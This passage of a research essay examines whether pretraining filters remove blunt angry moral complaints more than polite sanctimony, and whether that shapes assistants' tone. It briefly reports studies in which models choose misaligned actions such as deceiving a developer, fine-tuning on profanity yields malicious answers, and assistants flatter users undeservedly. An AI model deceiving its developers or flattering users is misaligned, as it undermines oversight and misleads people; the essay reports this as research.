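The 88.5% isn't a general error rate, because the researchers chose extra sentences on which the systems disagreed. For example, if annotators would keep 50% of the sentences that every system flags and 95% of the disputed ones, they would keep about 90% of a sample in which nine-tenths of the sentences are disputed, but only 73% if half are disputed. Agreement among the students was also moderate, with a kappa of 0.46. The researchers asked them to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, so they could think a sentence was toxic and still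 want to keep it.

The researchers selected sentences that mention gender or regional origin, so their results don't show how many complaints about wages or landlords the filters would remove. An overall removal rate calculated from the paper could also be wrong, because its counts of flagged and unflagged sentences (72,659 and 257,210) add up to more than the total it reports.

### Pages about harm and harmful pages

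In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sorted whole pages by whether they promote something harmful ("toxic") or only discuss it ("topical"). For example, a history of riots is topical, while a page that promotes ethnic hatred is toxic. They had GPT-4o label a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
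| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological, such as misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: all categories | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical: hate and violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Topical: all categories | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Filtering reduced the share of toxic sexual pages in the corpus but not the share of hateful ones. These shares don't show what fraction of each kind of page the filters kept. The filters also remove a great deal of commercial text, such as shopping pages, so hateful pages can make up a larger share of what is left even if the filters remove many of them.

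Pages that discuss hate and violence gained far more than pages that promote them. Common Crawl had about six pages discussing them for each page promoting them, and FineWeb had about twelve. The toxic shares are so small that rounding could change these ratios a lot, but the direction fits the claim that filters remove blunt anger and keep polite sanctimony. Detached writing about hate isn't sanctimony, though, and most of it is probably news and reference material.

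The labels are also least reliable for hate and violence, the category that matters most here. Mendu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of human experts on 491 pages. The experts agreed with 73% of GPT-4o's toxic labels in this category, and GPT-4o found 61% of the pages the experts had labelled toxic. Many of the errors were on pages that neutrally reported a hateful incident. C4 and FineWeb contain more news than Common Crawl does, so some of their pages labelled hateful may be ordinary reporting.

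Some blunt anger would count as toxic and some as safe. One example of toxic ideological content is a Reddit thread whose web address includes "why-are-conservatives-so-fucking". But a post that curses an employer over missing wages would fall outside all five of the study's categories of harm and count as safe. Sanctimony would mostly count as safe too, so the audit can't be used to compare the two registers.

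### What developers say they filter

Developers of open models now differ a lot in whether they filter for toxicity at all. Some, including the developers of Apertus, score the text of pages for toxicity. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, includes toxicity filtering among its standard steps, but sets an extremely low threshold for its quality classifier, to remove only noise from web pages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a dedicated classifier for sensitive content, followed by scores for accuracy, grammar, depth, safety and other qualities. Its developers kept only documents rated high quality on these scores combined.

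*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), the report on a set of Portuguese-language models, describes a filtering method that is more useful to outsiders. The developers moved documents with a toxicity score above 3 into a separate part of the corpus for other researchers to study. Anyone who reads Portuguese could label the tone of these documents and see how much justified anger was set aside.

Other developers mainly block web addresses. *K2-V2* (2025) lists address filtering, line-by-line cleaning, quality filtering, removal of personal information and deduplication, but no toxicity classifier. The web steps in Olmo 3 are similar. An older report, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), explains that its developers filtered adult pages only by address because classifiers that read the text tend to remove too much writing by minorities, and word lists remove legal and medical pages. They still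 used a toxicity classifier's most extreme results to help choose which words in an address to treat as suspicious.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, is the most detailed recent account. It describes no toxicity filter for web text, but the quality filtering is severe. The developers separated out mathematics, code and science pages because the usual rules would have removed 80–88% of the technical text they wanted. The remaining English pages went through the following steps.

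| Step | English web text left (trillions of tokens) | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| After separating technical pages | 100.8 | – |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 47.0 | 53% |
| Rules about length, format and similar signals | 14.9 | 68% |
| Quality classifier | 6.7 | 55% |

After deduplication, the last two steps of Reflection AI's pipeline kept 57% of the science text but only 14% of the general English text, which presumably contains most moral argument, angry or polite. The quality classifier was trained on a language model's judgments, and the test cases included well-written pages on taboo subjects. Reflection AI doesn't report results by tone, so it's unclear whether the classifier is harsh or lenient towards a well-argued rant.

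Deduplication might remove more sanctimony than anger, because an angry forum post usually exists in one place, while a company may repeat its statement of values on hundreds of pages. *Olmo 3* describes removing repeated passages of 500 bytes or more while keeping at least one copy. This would greatly reduce the number of copied mission statements and barely affect original complaints. That is a guess, but the possibility is a reason not to judge a corpus by its toxicity filter alone.

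Developers also repeat the pages they rank highest. *Olmo 3* gives an example in which the lowest-ranked 40% of pages are left out and the top 5% appear seven times. The developers ranked pages within each topic, so a political rant was ranked against other political pages rather than chemistry lessons. The classifier's approved examples, like DCLM's, were mostly conversations with AI assistants. If polite essays resemble these conversations more than rants do, the developers may have repeated the essays several times and left the rants out. Retention rates should therefore measure the average number of copies of each page, which can be more than one.

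The leading laboratories disclose much less. The survey by Stranisci and Hardmeier quotes Google's report on Gemini, which mentions "safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies" without giving details. Outsiders can't tell whether those policies count a tenant's swearing as harmful.

Anthropic has published one detailed filtering experiment, on dangerous knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The models' ability to predict ordinary prose didn't drop significantly. Because this kind of filter selects by topic, there is no obvious reason it would remove an angry complaint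 about wages more often than a polite one. A laboratory can therefore filter its data heavily for safety without changing the moral tone of the corpus much.

### A two-stage example

A hypothetical example starts with the billion-word corpus from the first section, where a toxicity filter kept 40% of the blunt anger, 90% of the polite sanctimony and 90% of all text. A strict quality filter then keeps 1% of the remaining anger, 5% of the remaining sanctimony and 10% of all remaining text.

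| | Before filtering | After the toxicity filter | After the quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt anger | 20 million words (2%) | 8 million (0.9%) | 80,000 (0.09%) |
| Polite sanctimony | 20 million words (2%) | 18 million (2%) | 900,000 (1%) |
| All text | 1,000 million words | 900 million | 90 million |
| Words of sanctimony per word of anger | 1 | 2.25 | 11.25 |

The quality filter multiplies the ratio of sanctimony to anger by five, yet both registers end up with a smaller share of the corpus.

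Repeating some pages more than others can change the shares again. If the developer repeated the sanctimonious pages twice and the average page 1.5 times, sanctimony's share would rise from 1% to about 1.3%. In a corpus of a trillion words, blunt anger's 0.09% share is about 900 million words, so even after these harsh filters a large model would have enough examples to learn it.

### How to test the filters directly

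A direct test would be fairly easy, since many of the filters are public. A researcher would collect passages about the same subjects, such as unpaid wages, bad landlords and political scandals, in four combinations of wording and stance: blunt anger, hostile sanctimony, civil complaint and polite sanctimony. The comparison between polite sanctimony and civil complaint matters most, because it separates a preference for sanctimony from a preference for politeness.

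Some passages should come from real pages, and others should be rewrites that change only the tone. Rewrites make cleaner comparisons, but filters may treat them differently from ordinary web text. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that the classifier that did best on documents written by a language model made their filtering of real pretraining data less effective when they added it to their pipeline.

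At least three people should label each passage without seeing the filters' scores or knowing which version the researcher meant to write. They would judge separately whether the wording is hostile or profane, whether the writer complains about a wrong, and whether the writer claims to be morally better than others. The researcher should publish the labelers' disagreements, because people may well differ about what counts as sanctimonious.

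The filters should include Shutterstock's list, Gopher's rules, Dolma's toxicity classifiers and HateBERT, with the thresholds their developers released. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) uses ten small public classifiers, four for topic and six for quality, including DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's. Some developers keep a fixed percentage of pages rather than set a fixed score, so the researcher would also need to score a random sample of web pages to find the cutoff. Each filter should run alone and then in a realistic sequence, since the overlap between filters affects how much they remove together.

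Several other differences could distort the results:

- **Length:** the versions need similar word counts, and they should appear in full pages of similar length, because many rules reject short pages.
- **Dialect:** each dialect should appear equally often in every register.
- **Identity terms:** a group's name should appear in all versions of a passage or in none. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that Shutterstock's list matched 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people.
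- **Source:** forum posts should be compared with forum posts and columns with columns.

Matching sources is the right control for testing whether a filter reacts to tone, but it would hide any bias that comes from where people write. The researcher should therefore also label a random sample of unfiltered pages and report retention rates without matching sources.

Strict filters require a lot of passages. If x of n sanctimonious passages and y of n angry ones survive, the retention ratio is x / y, and the standard error of its natural logarithm is roughly

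√(1/x − 1/n + 1/y − 1/n)

If 50 of 1,000 sanctimonious passages and 10 of 1,000 angry ones survive, the ratio of survival rates is 5, but the 95% interval runs from about 2.6 to 9.8. With 10,000 of each and the same survival rates, the interval runs from 4.0 to 6.2. Several versions of one passage aren't independent, so the researcher should calculate the final intervals by resampling whole subjects. People can't easily label tens of thousands of passages, but they could check a sample and let a language model label the rest, as long as the researcher measures how often the model is wrong in each register.

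## How filtered training data affects a model's moral style

Even if filters greatly change the balance between blunt anger and polite sanctimony in a corpus, a model's answers may change much less. During pretraining, a model learns which text tends to follow which context. A prompt full of swearing strongly predicts more angry text, and a model that was trained on some angry text can continue in the same register. After a neutral prompt, the register of the answer depends on how often each register followed similar text in training. Filtering should therefore matter most when the prompt doesn't signal a register.

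### Open prompts and angry prompts

Bayes' rule combines the two influences:

odds of sanctimony after a prompt = odds of sanctimony in the corpus × likelihood ratio of the prompt

The odds are the probability of sanctimonious text divided by the probability of angry text. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the prompt given that sanctimonious text follows it, divided by its probability given that angry text follows it.

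In the two-stage example from the last section, filtering raised the odds of sanctimony from 1 to 11.25. The table below applies the rule to three invented prompts, using guesses for how much more typical each prompt is of angry text. It counts only angry or sanctimonious continuations, although most continuations of the first prompt would be neither.

| Prompt | Times more typical of anger | Angry continuations, unfiltered corpus | Angry continuations, filtered corpus |
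|---|---|---|---|
| "My landlord kept my deposit." | 1 | 50% | 8% |
| "My landlord kept my deposit and I am livid." | 20 | 95% | 64% |
| "That thieving bastard kept my deposit." | 500 | 99.8% | 98% |

On these figures, the filtered model would rarely sound angry by default but would almost always sound angry when a prompt began with an insult. The calculation assumes the filter removes anger evenly from every context. If it removed nearly all the anger about landlords but kept the anger about football referees, the model would have to generalize from how angry fans write to how angry tenants write.

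A model may also recognise a kind of text that it has hardly seen. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models trained with one subject filtered out could still tell it apart from other subjects almost as well as unfiltered models could. The gap shrank as the models got larger. The researchers suspect that the models were separating familiar from unfamiliar text. A model trained without blunt anger might likewise identify an angry post without being able to write a convincing one.

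### Toxicity filters and quality filters

No known pretraining experiment has measured moral style. The closest ones measure toxicity, which overlaps with blunt anger but hardly at all with polite sanctimony.

The largest set of experiments comes from Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and varied the age, sources or filtering of the training text. To filter for toxicity, they removed documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective.

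They then gave each model a set of prompts, generated 25 continuations of each prompt, and counted how often at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on labelled examples to test how well the models recognised toxicity, and also fine-tuned them to answer questions on a range of subjects. These are the results for C4, starting from a version without its word list.

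| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Change in toxicity recognition | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | – | – |
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| C4's word list | 79% | 31.8% | 74.7% | −1.8% | Not reported |
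| Removal of the least toxic text | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter cut toxic output substantially, but the model still produced at least one toxic continuation for more than half of the toxic prompts. These figures also allow a rough check of the rule above. If the 25 continuations of each prompt are independent and every prompt in a set is equally risky, then a rate P for the whole batch implies a rate p for a single continuation of

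p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/25)

The probability of a toxic continuation fell from about 7.2% to 3.1% after toxic prompts, and from about 2.1% to 0.9% after harmless ones. In both cases the odds dropped to about 0.4 times their former level, as Bayes' rule predicts if a filter thins out toxic text evenly. A prompt protects a rare register from filtering only if it makes that register by far the most likely choice. The "thieving bastard" prompt does this, but the toxic prompts didn't, because most of their continuations were harmless even before filtering.

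Perspective both selected the training text and graded the output, so the results are hard to interpret. Because swearing raises its scores so much, the filtered models may have sworn less without becoming less hostile. A lofty, self-congratulating answer would also usually have counted as a success.

The quality filter increased toxic output rather than reducing it. Longpre and colleagues used a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and selected websites. When they kept the 46% of C4 that it scored highest, toxic output after harmless prompts rose from 41.8% to 44.7%. Toxicity recognition improved by 1.8%, and question answering by 0.7% on average. Milder versions of the filter also increased toxic output.

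Documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores, and high-quality and low-quality text contained about the same amount of profanity. The researchers suggest that books explain much of this, because they are well edited but contain strong language and sex. Quality filtering of this kind therefore doesn't seem to make a model more polite. An educational filter, which removes a larger share of forum posts, might have a different effect.

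The smaller changes could be noise, since the paper's two sets of results for the model trained on unfiltered C4 differ by 1.6 points on one recognition test (89.0 and 87.4). Removing the highest-quality text raised toxic output about as much as removing the lowest-quality text did, so the quality score poorly predicts which documents make a model toxic.

### Early warnings about dialect

Researchers warned in two 2021 studies that making models less toxic could also make them worse at minority dialects. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) started with GPT-2 medium, which OpenAI had already pretrained. They tested four ways to make it less toxic: further training on non-toxic comments, two methods of steering its choice of words, and generating ten answers and keeping the least toxic one.

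Steering hurt the models' ability to predict some kinds of harmless text more than others. With one method, perplexity (higher is worse) rose 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups. The other method, at full strength, raised perplexity on African American English from about three times that on white-aligned English to almost 400 times. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models tended to change the subject when prompted in African American English.

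Xu and colleagues blame biased labels like those Sap and colleagues found in training data for toxicity classifiers. A pretraining filter using the same kind of classifier could cause similar damage, but Xu and colleagues didn't test one. Longpre and colleagues cite a study by Welbl and colleagues as a similar warning that also covers data filters. Neither Xu's group nor Welbl's discusses how the models moralize.

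### Adding 4chan to the training data

If toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity, it might also make toxicity easier to control. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up as much as 25% of the total, and they trained two models on each mixture.

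Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Inside the network, a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction, which one can write as a vector v of length 1. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions lie close together. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, for all j other than i

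A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it points the same way as one of them or exactly the opposite way. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only 4 dimensions, a concept that was rare in training was more entangled than the rest, but became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is entangled with slang, for example, pushing a model away from toxicity also pushes it away from slang.

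To look for a similar effect in Olmo-1B, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each of the network's 384 attention heads (small components that combine information from different words) to detect toxic text from the head's activity. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained without any. This gain was small, but the 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate.

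The researchers used those heads to steer the model, shifting the activity of the 30 most accurate ones away from toxicity as it generated text. They also tried a written instruction to be respectful and two common kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The table gives the toxicity, from 0 to 100, of continuations on ToxiGen, a test that uses prompts about minority groups.

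| | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic by default than the one trained without it, but less toxic after every intervention. This advantage after intervention shrank when 4chan made up more than about 10–15% of the training text. Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering made little difference.

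The last two rows of the table compare models that were post-trained the same way, so they come closest to testing whether a filter's effects survive that stage. The models still differed after DPO, but in the opposite direction. A filter that makes a pretrained model politer could therefore make the finished assistant ruder, and its effect on sanctimony could be just as hard to predict. But Li and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective and didn't look at moral style. Text from 4chan is also a poor substitute for blunt anger, because it contains a lot of bigotry and trolling and probably few complaints about unpaid wages.

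Other researchers have also found that filtering changes a model's toxicity less reliably than its knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained without text about biological threats still lacked that knowledge after attempts to retrain them. The researchers contrast this with two studies of filtering for toxic or harmful text, in which the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. One possible reason is that a model can't infer missing facts from the rest of its training data, but can learn a rude manner from novels, quotations and films.

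### Fine-tuning on profanity and moral language

Two small experiments changed the wording of training text on purpose, which none of the pretraining studies did. Both concern fine-tuning.

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an attempt to change a model's style without changing its content. "Emergent misalignment" means that training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. The experimenter collected encyclopedia-style answers about random Wikipedia topics and had a language model rewrite them with frequent swearing. Two models screened out rewrites that had become objectionable in other ways, leaving about 2,000 entries. The experimenter then fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, on the profane answers and another copy on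 the originals.

The profane version differed in more than its vocabulary. When a user said they were bored, it swore at them, insulted them and offered to get them out of their rut. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed far-left policies, such as a global minimum wage, and argued for their benefits. Of the 75 answers that an automatic evaluator had rated worst, the experimenter judged 10 clearly malicious and 2 merely selfish. The other copy gave no malicious answers. Nearly all of the profane version's behavior seemed to the experimenter to fit the character of a person who swears a lot.

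This suggests that a model associates profanity with a whole way of talking and perhaps with a set of opinions. If so, removing profane text could affect more than a model's choice of words. But the evidence is thin. One person made most of the judgments, family members checked only ten of them, and the experimenter had read just 30 of the training entries. The rewriting may have changed the attitude of some answers as well as their wording.

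For the other experiment, the researchers wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animal welfare, 100 pairs for each of ten features of style. In the pairs for moral vocabulary, one passage might describe a "moral duty" to free a trapped animal and call neglect "cruelty", while the other described a "protocol" and a "contamination risk". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on 100 passages at a time and repeated each run with five random seeds.

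Both models were tested on 50 questions by comparing the probabilities they assigned to two prepared answers, one that put animal welfare first and one that acknowledged the harm but accepted it. Compared with the neutral passages, passages with moral vocabulary moved both models towards the first answer. Passages with hedging words ("may", "possibly") moved them towards the second.

That is some evidence that training on text that states moral judgments makes a model more likely to state them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of register, because passages about moral duty and passages about contamination also make different claims. The models only chose between answers, so it is unknown whether their own writing became preachier. The scores also partly reflect damage from fine-tuning, since most of the passages, whatever their style, made the smaller model favor the welfare answer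 less than it had originally.

We can't infer much from either result about how large an effect pretraining filters have, if any. Fine-tuning uses a small, uniform set of examples at the very end of training, and all 2,000 encyclopedia answers were profane. In a pretraining corpus, blunt anger is thinly scattered among all kinds of other text. Training on many concentrated examples of a register can change a model a lot, even if removing scattered examples of it changes almost nothing.

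### Which effects last through post-training

The best evidence that pretraining choices can outlast post-training comes from a study that varied what the text was about. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because they have read so much about badly behaved AI. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and changed only the text about AI. For one model, they used a list of terms to flag such text, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other documents. For two others, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

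They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. On the main set of questions, before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned action (deceiving a developer, for example) at these rates:

| Training text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% |

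All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time, a gap of 25 points, down from 36.

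So changing a small share of the pretraining text can affect a finished model. Filtering alone also had a clear effect on the pretrained model, although adding good examples had a much larger one. But as with the 4chan models, one effect reversed. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text.

There are two reasons to expect a weaker effect on tone. First, Tice and colleagues point out that their post-training data dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and hardly touched the risks in their test. This is partly why some of the pretraining effect remained after post-training. Developers do aim post-training at tone, so they are more likely to overwrite a model's earlier tone. Second, the added documents had little effect on broad personality traits such as agreeableness,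 which suggests that what a model learned about AI in high-stakes situations didn't spread to its general manner. But the tests were multiple-choice, and a model's manner might show up only when it writes freely.

### Post-training as the rival explanation

A simpler explanation for preachy assistants is that developers train them to talk that way, usually without meaning to. Post-training rewards the answers that people or models score highly, and they may give higher scores to answers with a lofty or cautious tone.

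De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) observed something close to this in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4, which was already an assistant, to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from classic books. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight answers arguing from one of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared the answers in pairs and picked the better argument from each pair, and training made answers like the winners more likely.

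After two passes through the dilemmas, the model used "must" and "should" more often, by about one standard deviation, or about a quarter of one after adjusting for answer length. These words had the strongest link to reward of the features the researchers tracked. The model also used fewer words like "because" and "though", so its answers contained less explanation and fewer concessions. On a separate set of everyday advice questions, the share of evasive, indirect answers fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

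The model's judgment didn't improve to match. It picked the correct moral of a fable 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%, and became slightly more willing to accept a user's framing of a problem.

This is direct evidence that post-training can make a model's moral language more commanding without changing the pretraining corpus. Commanding language is common in moralizing text. In Becker and colleagues' German corpus, modal verbs such as "must" and "should" appeared in 71% of the clear cases of moralization and 22% of the clear non-cases. But De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues didn't measure self-praise or condescension. They also told the model to write as a philosophical scholar, which may have encouraged solemn prose.

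Post-training often pushes models towards flattery instead. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often assistants praised users more than they deserved. In moral reasoning, the rate was 41.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On economics questions, Claude's rate was only 1.3%. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) cites similar results for Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Human commenters often told them they were at fault, while GPT-4-generation models tended to be supportive and gloss over the wrongdoing.

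These assistants seem too soft on their users, which is nearly the opposite of scolding them. A model can still do both, for instance by praising a user's question as thoughtful and then lecturing the user. But anyone who wants to explain sanctimony in assistants should first check how often it occurs.

Developers also choose a model's tone deliberately. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, quotes a developer's rule that an assistant should avoid "condescending, patronizing, dismissive, or judgmental language". An assistant successfully trained to follow that rule could sound modest even if its pretraining corpus was full of sanctimony.

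Swearing is a clearer case. The profanity experimenter reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3.1 wouldn't swear when asked to imitate a sailor or a drill sergeant, and swore only when directly told to. The pretraining data for such models almost certainly include plenty of examples of sailors swearing, so post-training is a likelier cause than filtering. The automatic evaluators in that experiment also marked down harmless profane answers, even when instructed to ignore the language. Using similar evaluators to reward answers in post-training would discourage blunt anger, however the pretraining data had been filtered.

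The two explanations can also overlap. When a language model judges the answers, its ratings depend partly on its own pretraining. A judge trained on a filtered corpus might rate polite sanctimony above blunt anger because sanctimony was more common in its training data. Pretraining filters would then affect an assistant through the judge's ratings as well as through the assistant's own training data.

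### The comparison that would separate them

To find out how much filters contribute to sanctimony, researchers would pretrain one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then give both the same post-training with the same outside judge. They would record how often each model gives sanctimonious moral answers before and after post-training. The following results are invented to show how to read the outcome.

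| Before: unfiltered, filtered | After: unfiltered, filtered | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 15%, 15% | The filter has no effect, and post-training adds sanctimony |
| 5%, 10% | 15%, 15% | The filter has an effect, but post-training removes it |
| 5%, 10% | 10%, 15% | The filter's effect lasts, and post-training adds to it |
| 5%, 10% | 15%, 10% | Post-training reverses the filter's effect |

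A third model should be trained on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random from the same topics and sources. Otherwise the filtered model might differ only because its training data contained fewer forums or less about politics. Most prompts should leave the register open, for example by giving a plain account of a dispute with a landlord and asking for an opinion, while some should ask for anger outright. People should label the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and record blunt anger and civil complaint as well as sanctimony. A Perspective score can't replace these labels, for the same reason that it can't settle the question in the existing experiments.

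The experiment would need about 2,000 independent answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 12% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need several training runs of each kind, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance.

Training models on filtered and unfiltered text to compare them is now affordable, at least for small models. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, while each of Li and colleagues' took under 200 chip-hours (less than 12 hours on 16 H100s). Changing only the end of pretraining may also be enough. When Tice and colleagues added their documents about well-behaved AI during only the last 1% or so of pretraining, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were there throughout. A team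 could therefore start with an existing open model, train one copy further on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, and put both through the same post-training. If this late change had no effect on tone, full pretraining runs would still be necessary to rule out an effect that develops more slowly.

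## Whether discarded anger carries moral information

If a filter does favour polite sanctimony over blunt anger, and the difference reaches the finished model, something is lost only if the discarded anger contained information about right and wrong that the remaining text lacks. Philosophers disagree about how much anger can reveal about morality, though most of them write about angry people rather than training data. Psychologists have studied the narrower question of whether people who swear are more honest.

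### Anger as a fitting response

*The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) begins with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley Jr. Baldwin described what Black Americans had suffered. Buckley didn't dispute it, but warned that their anger would only make things worse for them. Srinivasan argues that this kind of reply skips the separate question of whether the anger fits the facts. If an unfaithful lover tells you not to get angry because your anger will only lead to more cheating, the prediction may be correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint.

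On Srinivasan's account, anger is apt only if someone really did something wrong, the angry person knows about it, that knowledge motivates the anger, and the anger is proportionate. Lifelong fury over a white lie about someone's cooking fails the last condition. A worker's anger at an employer over missing wages meets the first if the employer really kept the money, but nobody can tell whether that happened from the worker's swearing.

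Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. Someone who knows about an injustice and feels nothing is missing something, even if they behave perfectly. Anger is also a way to mark a wrong publicly and call on others to respond.

Toxicity scores, like Buckley's warning, concern the effects of what someone says rather than whether it is justified. A better classifier wouldn't easily fix this. Bertram (2019) points out in *Haters gonna hate* that calling anger apt requires an independent theory of what is morally wrong. A developer who wanted to keep only apt anger would first have to decide which complaints are justified.

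### From apt anger to a distorted corpus

The argument that filtering distorts the record of people's values has four steps:

1. Some anger fits a real wrong and expresses how bad it is.
2. Filters remove a larger share of this anger than of civil moral speech.
3. The remaining text doesn't convey the same information.
4. The filtered corpus therefore misrepresents what people value.

The first step matters less because anger doesn't have to be apt to reveal what someone values. A furious bigot's post reveals the bigot's values too, so a developer who wants an accurate record of people's values would have to keep it. Keeping only the justified anger means choosing a moral view to teach. Srinivasan's argument helps with that choice but has little bearing on how to keep an accurate record.

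The third step is the most doubtful, because the same complaint may survive in civil words. For example, the passage Srinivasan quotes from Baldwin's speech is plainly angry but contains no swearing or insults. A word list would be unlikely to remove it, although its mentions of a whip and of murdered children might raise a toxicity score.

Whether civil versions can stand in for angry ones depends on who writes them and what they are about. If a share q of the complaints about some subject are angry, and a filter keeps a share a of angry complaints and c of civil ones, then the share of all complaints about that subject that it keeps is

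a × q + c × (1 − q)

Suppose the filter keeps 20% of angry complaints and 90% of civil ones, and people complain equally often about unpaid wages and untidy gardens.

| Subject | Complaints before | Angry share | Complaints after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid wages | 1,000 | 60% | 480 |
| Untidy gardens | 1,000 | 10% | 830 |

The filtered text makes it look as if people complain about gardens 1.7 times as often as about wages. This distortion arises because people are angry more often about one subject than the other. If 60% of the complaints about each had been angry, the filter would have kept 480 of both, which is the correct balance.

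The same formula applies to groups of people. If warehouse workers usually complain bluntly and lawyers usually complain politely, the filter will remove more of the workers' complaints even when both groups make equally many. This is plausible because C4's word list removed pages in some dialects far more often than in others, though those pages weren't necessarily complaints. No known study has measured how often different groups express the same grievance politely.

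Srinivasan argues that for many people, depending on their upbringing, raising their voice is part of being angry, so they can't easily feel angry without acting angry. They could learn to be angry more quietly, but only through long retraining. This argument is about speech and facial expressions, and applies less clearly to writing, which people can revise before they post it. A corpus also combines many writers, so one worker's inability to complain politely matters less if a colleague has already made the same complaint politely.

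Even a faithful civil version may lose some information about how strongly the writer feels. Lafreniere, Moore and Fisher studied this in *The Power of Profanity* (2022), using two sets of real product reviews and four experiments. Calling a dishwasher "damn quiet" improved readers' attitudes towards it more than a milder intensifier such as "super" did, and readers rated reviews with swear words as more helpful. The effect disappeared when a review contained many swear words. Swearing can therefore convey something that a polite synonym doesn't, at least in small amounts. But this is evidence about what readers infer from swearing, not about whether they are right, and it comes from product reviews rather than moral complaints.

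### Rage with an aim and insults among friends

In *The Case for Rage* (2021), the philosopher Myisha Cherry defends a kind of anger she calls Lordean rage, after the poet and activist Audre Lorde. Cherry said in a 2021 interview with UC Riverside that this anger aims to change racist beliefs, policies and behaviour, not to eliminate anyone. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, she also argues that anger at racism implicitly shows that its victims have value and deserve respect.

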